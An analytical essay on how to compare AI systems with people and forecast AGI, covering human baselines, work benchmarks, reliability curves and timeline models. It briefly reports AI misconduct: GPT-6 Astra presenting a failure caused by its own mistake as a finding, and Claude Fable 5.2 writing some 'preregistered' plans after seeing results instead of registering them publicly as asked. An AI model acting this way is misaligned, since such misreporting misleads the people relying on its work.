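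The format of a test can also determine whether people or models score higher. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote puzzles about balanced scales in two versions with identical mathematics, one showing the scales in pictures and the other describing them in words. Models came close to mastering the verbal version but improved much more slowly on the pictures. Many people would probably find the pictures easier, since they wouldn't have to imagine the scales. Models could therefore outscore people on a test that used only words but score lower than people on one that used only pictures. This supports the framework's requirement to test each faculty in several formats.

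Equal time is harder to define. If a person and a model each get five minutes, the model may be able to write several drafts and choose between them. If both get unlimited time, the person becomes tired or bored. Burnell and colleagues don't include time in their list of conditions that should match. Measuring speed separately is probably better, as long as testers report how long each side had. In Burnell and colleagues' example, a system that books the right flight in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours to do it.

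Effort also affects the comparison. zxsimon worries that a test may not show the best a model can do, because performance varies with the wording of the instructions, and would prefer to test each model with a range of prompts and report a range of results. People's performance also depends on how testers motivate them, so comparing a carefully prompted model with a bored volunteer would be unfair to the volunteer.

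### The model alone or the whole system?

Modern AI products combine a model with instructions, search, other tools and sometimes further AI systems. Burnell and colleagues think testers should assess the whole system, including any built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, and the parts may be hard to separate. Testing the model alone would also reveal less about how the product performs in use. They add that the human brain has specialised parts too, and nobody tests these separately to decide how intelligent a person is.

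They admit the drawback that the intelligence we attribute to a model then depends on its harness. This is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are an extreme case of this dependence.

Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues suggest deciding for each test which tools to allow, and say that people should at least get the same tools that the AI systems are expected to use.

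That minimum is sensible, but it doesn't always make the comparison equal. Access to a programming language helps a model that can program but does little for the typical adult. Giving both access still makes sense if we want to know whom to hire for a job where everyone has a computer. If we want to know how well each reasons without help, it would be better to test them both without it.

DeepMind's case for testing the whole system seems right when the claim is about what a product can do. The score then applies only to that product in that configuration, so another company that puts the same model in different software can't assume it will get the same result.

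### The quality of human scores

These choices matter little if the data on human scores are poor. Estimating a percentile takes a fairly large sample. If a system beats exactly half of 30 people, its true percentile could plausibly be anywhere from about 32 to 68. With 1,000 people, the range narrows to about 47 to 53.

Small samples are especially troublesome for a profile with ten faculties, because any of the ten results could be wrong. A system that would outperform 60% of all eligible adults on every faculty has about a one-in-ten chance of appearing below the median on any given faculty when compared with a random sample of 30. If different people take each set of tests, there is a 64% chance that the system will appear to have at least one significant weakness. An unlucky sample could therefore give it the first profile instead of the second.

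Recent studies show how far common practice is from this ideal. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates how long a person would need for the tasks that AI models can do without writing out their reasoning. For 12 families of benchmarks that had no human timings, its researchers recruited people through their own professional networks and collected 733 attempts, 495 of them correct. Their records contain 31 participation entries, but the two sources of data identified participants differently, so the researchers can't say how many different people took part.

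The study discloses all this, and the sample may be adequate for its purpose, but colleagues and contacts of AI researchers are unlikely to resemble the median adult. The researchers also used times only from correct attempts. That makes sense for estimating how long a successful solution takes, but it means the times for hard problems come only from the people who solved them, and those people may well be faster than most.

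Reporting is often worse. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviewed papers from leading language-research venues in 2023–2025 that used people to judge longer texts written by AI. It checked for 20 basic items, such as how the researchers recruited people and how much the judges agreed. Papers often left out important items, and the real gaps are probably larger because the review counted an item as reported even when the information was inadequate. The people in these studies judged AI output rather than competing with it, so the findings aren't direct evidence of how well researchers report human baselines. But readers need to know who the participants were to interpret either kind of result.

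The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) covers human baselines, but only for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, AI developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them and how long they had to finish. They should also report any important differences between the human test and the AI test. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be impractical or uninformative. These recommendations would be just as useful for claims about AGI, since none of them is specific to chemistry or biology.

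### A standard that most people would fail

Some definitions of AGI set the human level so high that almost no human reaches it. Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is waiting for "true creativity" before calling AI general. This includes the ability to come up with the right scientific questions and hypotheses, which he said separates "great scientists from good scientists". By that standard, even good scientists fall short of general intelligence. His own company's framework is much less demanding. It compares systems with adults who finished secondary school, and it doesn't include creativity as a faculty because creativity may be hard to isolate and measure objectively.

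Critics of the stricter definitions object that people are the standard example of general intelligence, so a definition that excludes most people is wrong. They suspect that the error comes from the phrase "anything a human can do", which seems to describe an ordinary person but requires one system to match both Einstein at physics and a champion at chess. People can then call AGI distant because machines haven't reached a level that no person has reached either.

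The objection applies to DeepMind's framework too, though less obviously. Few people would be above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be. But people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, the share would be one in 11. On the same assumptions, roughly one person in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile on all ten.

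A standard for machines doesn't have to be one that any single person could meet. People specialise and rely on one another, so a lawyer who can't do chemistry asks a chemist. Customers bring legal, medical and programming questions to the same AI system, and its developer can run as many copies as it has computers for, so it makes sense to compare the system with a whole workforce. Many human achievements, such as new medicines and scientific theories, came from people who could do things that most others can't, so a machine with only the abilities of the median adult might change the world far less than people expect AGI to.

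The history of the term "artificial general intelligence" gives this reply some support. Burnell and colleagues trace it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who wanted systems usable in "essentially any phase of operations where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed", a range of work that no one person could cover.

The reply justifies using a pooled standard to ask whether AI could take over the work of a whole society, but falling short of that standard doesn't show that a machine lacks general intelligence, since every person who has ever lived falls short of it too. Some of the critics would use "AGI" for a machine that can do what an average person can, and "superintelligence" for one that matches the best people at everything. A system could reach the first milestone years before the second.

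Another proposal is to compare the system with a median person who has had a month of training in the task. The system wouldn't have to match a genius, but it also wouldn't get credit for beating people at chess who had never learned the rules. This would be expensive, because comparing a system with 30 people on each of ten tasks would mean paying for 300 months of training.

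## Do the remaining gaps limit what a system can do in practice?

Suppose a job has ten steps and fails if any step fails. A system succeeds at nine of the steps 99% of the time and at the other one 20% of the time. Its average success rate per step is 91%, but its chance of finishing the job is the product of all ten rates, or about 18%.

| | Average over the steps | Chance of finishing the job |
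|---|---|---|
| The system as it is | 91% | 18% |
| Nine strong steps perfected | 92% | 20% |
| Weak step raised to 60% | 95% | 55% |
| Weak step handed to a person who always succeeds | 99% | 91% |

One weak step clearly limits this job, whether or not a general score should penalise weak abilities. Perfecting the nine strong steps hardly helps. The system becomes useful with the person's help, even though its own abilities stay the same.

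The calculation assumes that the system gets one try at each step, that nobody corrects its mistakes, and that success at one step doesn't affect the chances at another. These assumptions often don't hold in real work. If the system could recognise a failure at the weak step and try up to ten times, it would get past that step 89% of the time and finish the job about 82% of the time. Programmers can often work this way because they can run the code and see whether it passes its tests. Starting again usually isn't possible after a mistake like sending a client the wrong contract.

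Whether retrying helps also depends on what the 20% means. If the weak step is reading a floor plan, the system may have a one-in-five chance of reading any given plan correctly, so more attempts will help. Or it may read a fifth of plans perfectly and be unable to read the rest, however many times it tries.

In some jobs, the steps don't depend on each other. If the ten steps were ten unrelated letters, the system would write about nine good ones, and the average would describe its usefulness quite well.

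### Three tests of paid work

OpenAI's GDPval, the oldest of three recent tests of paid work, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on real work products such as legal briefs and nursing care plans (OpenAI, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks*, 2025). The tasks cover most of the work activities that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists for those occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Expert graders compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which.

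*GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 had a win rate of 70.9% against the professionals in December 2025. OpenAI has since made a harder internal version with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 points more than its predecessor on that version, but gives no score for either model. The 70.9% is nearly a year old, and it can't be updated by adding 6.2 because the two figures come from different versions of the test.

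The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI on whole projects that freelancers did for pay. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, which represent more than 6,000 hours of work, or about 25 hours each on average, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a different cut of stone, and another wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. People judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's and whether a paying client would accept it.

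At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on six projects, or 2.5% of the total (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did so on 38 projects, or 15.8% (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*).

The later agents also had a better setup. They could use more than 30 professional applications, spend up to 24 hours on a project, and have a second agent criticise their work before they submitted it. Epoch AI thinks the first evaluations probably understated what the models could do. The better setup probably accounts for part of the rise, but the three newest models all had it and still ranged from 6.3% to 15.8%.

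On 2 November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test that puts each model in a simulated workplace for up to eight hours. It covers 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and finance. In the finance example that Under30CEO describes, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model must find the facts it needs among roughly 2,000 files.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall score, 12%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that every model scored zero in law and that only Carbon scored above zero in finance. Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* explains that the total is an average of equally weighted fields, some marked pass-or-fail and others given partial scores. The 12% is therefore not quite the share of assignments that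 Opus completed.

| Test | What the system receives | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Instructions and reference files for one piece of work | 70.9% (GPT-5.2, December 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief and files for a whole project | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, mid-2026) |
| GDPx | An assignment and a workplace to search | 12% (Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026) |

The oldest model has the highest score in the table, so the differences come mostly from the tests. None of the scores measures the share of all paid work that AI can do. SemiAnalysis chose fields where it expects AI to earn money first and left out others, such as government and insurance. It also got its assignments from 14 companies that sell training data to AI developers. Those companies have a commercial reason to find work that models can't yet do, so the assignments are probably harder than average,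 though that doesn't make them unrealistic.

### What a detailed prompt does for the model

SemiAnalysis thinks GDPval is too easy because each prompt includes every detail the model needs. Before the task begins, a person has already done part of the job by finding out what the client wants, deciding which documents matter and noticing any that are missing.

In the ten-step job, a system that finds the right figures among 2,000 files only 20% of the time will finish 18% of the time. If the prompt already contains the right figures, the same model can skip that step and will finish about 91% of the time.

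The early GDPval results fit this explanation. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* found that models did well on tasks that came with a brief, a dataset and clear requirements. They seemed to do less well in occupations where people have to build relationships or work out what a client really means. But occupations differ in many other ways too, so a better experiment would give one model the same assignments with and without the relevant facts in the prompt.

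The projects in the Remote Labor Index also come with a brief and the necessary files, so missing context can't fully explain low scores. Many of them require enough skill with design or video software to produce something a client would pay for.

The same weakness makes the work hard to check. One client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a dimensioned plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A checker would have to open the 3D file to see this.

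The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to do this kind of checking and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate on earlier models matched that of human judges. On newer models, it accepted far too many projects: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.25% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for comparing them. But an agent that relied on such a judge would often stop working on a project the client would reject.

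This limits how much retrying can help, but AI checking can still be useful. The critic agent in the newer evaluations is also an AI, and the Center for AI Safety says it improved the results.

### Two-thirds of the requirements

Work that meets most of its requirements can still be of little use. Epoch AI tested models on work that its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every submission if an employee had handed it in.

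In one task, Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. Astra gave the models too little room to respond, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader of the report would have needed to know the method well to see that the finding came from Astra's own mistake. The fault in Fable's chart was easier to see. Fable had many examples of Epoch's style to follow, but it put in too much information for the chart to be clear.

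Hong and colleagues warn that the 65% does not mean Epoch is 65% of the way to automating the work, since the models may have met the easier requirements first. They suggest this helps explain why AI's effect on the economy has grown more slowly than its benchmark scores. As long as a person has to find and fix the mistakes, the employer saves only part of the labour. Once the work is reliably acceptable, the employer can check it less closely, and the savings may rise suddenly.

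Epoch has already partly automated one task, making a basic chart, which Fable 5.1 usually gets right on the first try. Epoch also removed the task from the test. This keeps the test focused on what models can't do, but its average now leaves out a success. A measure of how much of Epoch's work AI can do should also count the removed task.

Newer models also fell short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. Two of the six have the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index, so a model can lead a composite index without producing work that Epoch would accept from an employee.

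### Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, and gave it several large assignments. He describes them in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. For this purpose, he defined AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. He acknowledges that this definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

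Some results had no obvious gap. He asked Fable to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a games console. He knew of no public instructions for this. Fable read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and wrote six games that worked on the first try.

Mollick also asked Fable for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about park and water projects before local governments invite bids. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan. But he stopped before the launch because he worried that customers would pay for something poor. The trial is good evidence that Fable can plan a business,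 but it didn't test whether Fable can run one.

The other two large assignments showed the gaps more clearly. Mollick asked Fable to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, in a form that people would enjoy. The first version was accurate but joyless. When he complained, Fable made a childish game about ringing bells. It also explained the rhythm of poems very confidently, without considering what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but had not detected any of them on its own.

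For the research assignment, Fable found that registrations of new companies in Colorado rose by about 17% after the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. Registrations in the United Kingdom fell by about 17% after the fee rose from £12 to £50. Later records of business activity didn't show matching changes, which suggests that many of the extra companies did little business. On a first read, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. It was 182 pages long because Fable answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had asked Fable to register its methods publicly in advance, but Fable kept the plans within the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

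Mollick calls Fable "almost" AGI, or jagged AGI, because it is still much worse than people at important parts of many tasks. He sees the remaining gaps in taste and judgement, and no longer thinks simple errors and invented facts are the main problem. He is not always sure whether he has found a weakness in Fable or just failed to explain what he wanted.

A person could often fill these gaps quickly. The tester spent less than an hour on the research paper and thinks it would otherwise have taken months of human work. However, nobody, including him, has fully checked the results, and checking may be the slowest part of the job. He also chose the assignments and judged most of the results himself, and no people did the same assignments for comparison. The trials show what the gaps look like, but we can't use them to estimate how often a typical user would run into one.

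### The same average, different reliability

A system that succeeds half the time is useful for only some jobs. METR therefore publishes a model's time horizon (the length of task it can do, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person) at 80% reliability as well as the usual 50%.

METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's results. In simplified form:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

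Here *t* is how long the task takes a skilled person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *k* is how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The two invented models below both have a 50% horizon of four hours, but *k* is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

| Length of task for a person | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
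| 16 hours | 20% | 33% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 20% |
| **Average** | **50%** | **50%** |

The models have the same average and the same 50% horizon, but the first has an 80% horizon of one hour and the second only 15 minutes. The first is better for an employer who wants hour-long tasks done without much supervision, while the second is better for someone who has very long problems and can easily recognise a correct solution. Even 80% is a modest standard for a sequence of tasks, since a model with that success rate on each task will complete five in a row only about a third of the time.

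A horizon doesn't show whether a model is consistent on any one task. A model with a 50% success rate might solve half the tasks every time and never solve the others, or it might have an even chance on each. Testers have to repeat each task to find out which. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK. Its average score per attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always failed the other questions, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five. At 92.5%, a user who asked each question once might not notice much wrong, but one who repeated a question would sometimes get a different answer.

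METR's approach also assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. This holds fairly well for programming, but not on the Remote Labor Index, where the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human working time increased. Models failed at some things that professionals do quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, but took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

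The ten-step job suggests one possible reason. Doubling the number of strong steps from nine to 18 lowers the system's chance of finishing only from 18% to 17%, while removing the weak step raises it to 91%. Whether a project includes something the system can't do may therefore matter much more than how long the project is.

### When the strengths are enough

Many uses of AI are unaffected by the gaps. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi predicts that Fable 5.2 won't be noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommends Fable 5.2 mainly for difficult, complex or long tasks. If that is right, the weaknesses that separate the two models rarely matter in everyday use.

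A system's strengths can also be enough for very large projects if a computer can check the work. Anthropic says one of its engineers asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, starting from an empty folder. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the model coordinated more than 1,000 other agents for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop and has a login screen and drivers for the keyboard and disk. This is a company's account of its own product, and a system that starts up may still have many faults. But the agents could test their code as they went, and Fable had no such test for the enjoyment of Auden's poetry.

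The most serious case is cyberattack. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in the framework it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating, but it was still weak elsewhere. It scored 41.4% on business workflows and 29.8% on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot. Fable 5.2 later scored 64.9% on RoboDojo. In November, Astra scored zero on GDPx's legal assignments.

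None of those weaknesses would matter much to someone who wanted to break into a computer network. An attacker can also tolerate a failure rate that no employer would accept. Suppose a system completes an attack 18% of the time, the success rate in our ten-step job. If it tries 20 similar targets and the results are independent, it has a 98% chance of breaking into at least one. An attacker usually knows whether an attempt has worked, and can do a step the system is bad at or hire someone else to do it.

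The real chance could be lower, because failed attempts can alert the defenders, and whatever stops the system at one target may stop it at the others. A gap can also protect people if it affects a step that the attacker can't do either. But a poor score for some other skill, such as reading contracts or handling a robot, adds nothing to that protection.

A measure based on gaps can therefore make a dangerous system look harmless. Under Google DeepMind's scheme, any system below the human median on one faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses", even if it is very good at attacking computer networks. Adding up a system's shortfalls relative to people leaves out how far it exceeds them in other areas. Averaging its scores helps little, because an exceptional ability in one area has only a small effect on the average. Assessing the danger requires testing the dangerous ability itself.

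They also have to know which version they are testing. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters, which block some requests, lowered the GDPx scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra. Astra moves from third place to first when the three fields where the filters intervened are excluded: cybersecurity, biology and alignment (whether models follow the rules they are given). The filtered score is the right one for a customer, because it describes the product on sale, but it is too low for someone assessing what could happen if the filters failed.

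## Can gaps or strengths tell us when general intelligence will arrive?

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had an AGI Score of 27%. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a score of 57%, a gain of 30 points in 29 months. If the score kept rising at that rate, it would reach 95% in September 2028 and 100% early in 2029.

Extending a total like this requires no opinion about which abilities are missing, but it does assume that the next 43 points will come as quickly as the last 30. None of those 30 came from long-term memory storage, where both models scored 0. A system that still scored 0 on storage could not get above 90% overall, and a straight-line projection doesn't account for that limit.

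For other totals, nobody knows which value would amount to AGI. One is Epoch's index, which has been rising by about 14 points a year. Another is AI company revenue. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calculates that this revenue, then about $20 billion and growing roughly fourfold a year, would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, gives this calculation some weight but finds it unclear what revenue would count as AGI.

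### Khoja's list of what is missing

The alternative is to list the missing abilities and estimate how long each will take. Khoja and Hiscott did this for the AGI Score in October 2025, advising readers to focus on "where models still fall short". They sorted the advances needed into three sizes:

- "business-as-usual" research and engineering, which improves models gradually
- a "standard breakthrough", comparable to the first reasoning models in 2024
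- a "paradigm shift", comparable to pretrained transformers, the design behind today's language models

The table combines their assignments with the points GPT-5 lacked.

| Ability | Points missing | Evidence they cited | Advance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory storage | 10 | Models stop learning after training | Standard breakthrough |
| Speed | 7 | Slower than people at some tasks with sound, images and computers | Business as usual |
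| Visual processing | 6 | 70.8% on a test of spatial reasoning, against 88.9% for people | Business as usual |
| Working memory | 6 | 59.7% on a test of remembering spaces, below the average person | Business as usual |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 6 | Invented answers to more than 30% of SimpleQA questions | Business as usual |
| Auditory processing | 4 | A start-up's voice models outperformed those of the leading companies | Business as usual |
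| On-the-spot reasoning | 3 | Worse at visual puzzles than at the same puzzles in words | Business as usual |

The remaining point is for general knowledge, which they left out because models already know more than people do. No item on the list needed a paradigm shift.

They thought hallucination (inventing facts) was tractable because Anthropic's models already did it much less than OpenAI's. They attributed the models' weakness in reasoning to perception. An engineer had enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic, and the models did much worse, although a person would hardly notice the difference.

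Some of these estimates depend on trends too. On the spatial test, part of Apple's SPACE benchmark, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% fifteen months later. At that pace, a model would match the human average by mid-2026. IntPhys 2, which tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, had no such trend because the best models were barely better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott expected general progress to raise those scores as well, but that forecast is much closer to a guess.

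They were least certain about storage. They expected one breakthrough to be enough, partly because the leading companies were already working on it and had ideas close to existing methods, such as updating a model's internal settings as it works.

Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. His 50% date is only a few months later than the date from the straight-line projection. This agreement is weak support for either date, because the line has only two points and his date depends on a breakthrough in storage.

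### The list a year later

His prediction about reasoning has been the most accurate. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 have since risen sharply. This fits his view that ordinary work would close the gap, though practice on similar puzzles may explain some of the rise.

The evidence on vision is more mixed. Gemini models improved only slowly on Galatzer-Levy and colleagues' picture puzzles, and without human scores we can't tell whether the newest one has caught up with people. Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2 suggest that hallucination has become less of a problem, but one user's impression can't show whether the model would earn the AGI Score's points for accuracy.

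There is less evidence on hearing, speed and working memory, because companies rarely report results for them in the form the AGI Score needs. Running the newest models on SPACE, IntPhys 2, SimpleQA and MindCube (the test of remembering spaces) would be a cheap way to check much of his forecast.

Storage seems to have changed least. Khoja and Hiscott would presumably treat the software that preserved Astra's reasoning during games as a workaround rather than long-term memory. The breakthrough may still come in time for Khoja's dates, but a year of rapid progress in other areas is weak evidence that it will.

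### Why the last gap sets the date

If AGI requires every ability, it arrives when the last gap closes. That is usually later than the date we would expect for any one gap, even if all the gaps are equally hard to close.

Suppose each gap takes one, two or three years to close, with equal probability, and the gaps close independently. The expected time for each is two years. The expected time until all of them have closed is longer:

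| Number of gaps | Expected time for each | Expected time for the last | Chance that all close within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 67% |
| 2 | 2 years | 2.4 years | 44% |
| 5 | 2 years | 2.9 years | 13% |
| 10 | 2 years | 3.0 years | 2% |

Someone who correctly forecast when each of five gaps would close, and then averaged the dates, would expect AGI about ten months too early. In practice the error could be much larger, because a single gap might take ten years to close.

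If the gaps shared a cause and one advance closed all five at once, the expected wait would be two years again. Much of the disagreement about dates is therefore about whether the gaps are separate problems. Someone who expects AI to speed up AI research will expect the remaining gaps to close in quicker succession, since faster research would help with all of them.

The same reasoning applies to Khoja's seven abilities. If all seven had to reach full marks and did so independently, each would need about a 91% chance of getting there by the end of 2028 for the overall chance to be 50%. But he forecast a total above 95%, which leaves room for four missing points. The AGI Score awards four points for avoiding invented facts, so a model could meet his threshold while still getting many facts wrong. A model could therefore reach a very high total noticeably earlier than it gains every ability.

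### Four tests that one system must pass

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has a long-running question about when the first "weakly general" AI system will be announced. One system has to meet all of these criteria:

- pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text
- score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether it can work out what a pronoun refers to
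- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play

A developer can't pass by joining four specialised programs. The system must be unified enough, for example, to explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game.

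Each criterion is supposed to be easy for a typical university-educated person. AI systems now do much harder mathematics than the SAT, but once a system meets the SAT criterion, further progress in mathematics can't bring the date forward. Suppose a system has passed three of the tests and its score on the fourth rises from 20 to 40 in a year, when forecasters had expected 60. Its average over the four tests has gone up, but the forecasters have good reason to choose a later date.

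The recorded forecasts have moved later in this way. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a betting market based on the Metaculus question, records that the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025 when the market opened. On 26 July 2026, the median listed on Metaculus was 23 August 2028, almost three years later, while Epoch's index and most other totals had gone up.

A forecast can move later even if the original forecasters reasoned well. A median of October 2025 leaves a 50% chance that the event will happen after that date. If it hasn't happened by then, half of the original probability is ruled out, and the new median is the date that used to be the 75th percentile, even if nobody has learned anything else.

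People also disagreed about which criterion would be met last. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test would be, because it is the only adversarial one. A judge can look for whatever the machine does worst and keep asking about it. One trader in the betting market bet against 2025 because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. Companies have little commercial reason to teach a leading model to play a game from 1984, so part of the delay may be due to a lack of interest in the test rather than a lack of ability.

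### Adding up the gaps

Khoja's abilities can improve at the same time. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used a different structure, in which each gap closes after the one before it. This was part of the research for AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. They called the method "benchmarks and gaps":

Time to the goal = time to saturate a benchmark + time to close the remaining gaps

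Their goal was a *superhuman coder*, a narrower target than AGI. This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but 30 times faster. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has engineers, using 5% of its computing power.

The benchmark was RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that a computer can grade. The median person scored 0.66 after eight hours, and the best AI in spring 2025 scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the test as saturated at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best person could achieve. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past AI scores and projected that AI would reach 1.5 in 2026.

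Then they listed what a system with that score would still lack. The table gives each forecaster's median estimate of the months needed to close each gap at the 2024 rate of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing month-long projects | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handling very large programs | 3 | 3 | 11 |
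| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Running several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Learning a company's specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of the medians** | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

Their forecasts came from a simulation, not from the sums. It drew a time for each gap, and the times were usually all long or all short, because difficulties in one area probably go with difficulties in another. It then shortened the total to allow for AI speeding up the research.

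Adding medians also understates the expected wait, because the time needed to close a gap can exceed its median by much more than it can fall short of it. Lifland's estimate for working without tests or detailed instructions had a median of 6 months and a one-in-ten chance of exceeding 45 months. The distribution he used has an average of about 21 months.

That estimate was very rough. He guessed that working without automatic feedback would take an extra 1 to 18 months, multiplied this by 2 to 10 because real work is even vaguer, and took 10 to 50% of the result because earlier progress would already have covered part of it. He had a language model, o3-mini, combine the ranges and thought its answer looked about right. The method lets others see and criticise his assumptions, but it doesn't make them accurate.

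The resulting dates varied widely. In April 2025, Lifland's version gave a median of December 2028. A month later, after criticism of the model, he corrected it and got March 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2095. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* reports that FutureSearch's version gave January 2032, and that the company's overall forecast, which allowed for factors outside the model, was November 2033.

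*Comments on AI 2027* objects that people are bad at predicting what a task requires, so they find more gaps once the original ones have closed. Chess is the usual example, because people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play it well. A respondent in the same discussion concedes that this history is a warning, but argues that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from what a superhuman coder or AGI would need. The row for overlooked gaps is meant to allow for this problem, but nobody can estimate it from evidence, and the forecasters' medians for it range from 3 months to almost 15.

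### The same forecasters return to trends

In May 2025, Lifland still gave the benchmarks-and-gaps method more weight than extending a simple trend, because the method considered the gaps explicitly. The current version of his group's model mostly extends trends. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates when there will be an *automated coder*, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The estimate is based on three rising quantities: METR's time horizon, company revenue and *uplift*, or how many times faster AI makes the engineers.

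They preferred uplift because they had a clearer idea of what its value would be when an automated coder arrived. In the simple version, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

Months remaining = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here *u* is the uplift now, *U* is the uplift at the goal and *d* is the doubling time in months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated that engineers were already twice as fast, that the doubling time was 5 months and that the goal was an uplift of 20. The extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1, would have to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028 when counted from August 2026.

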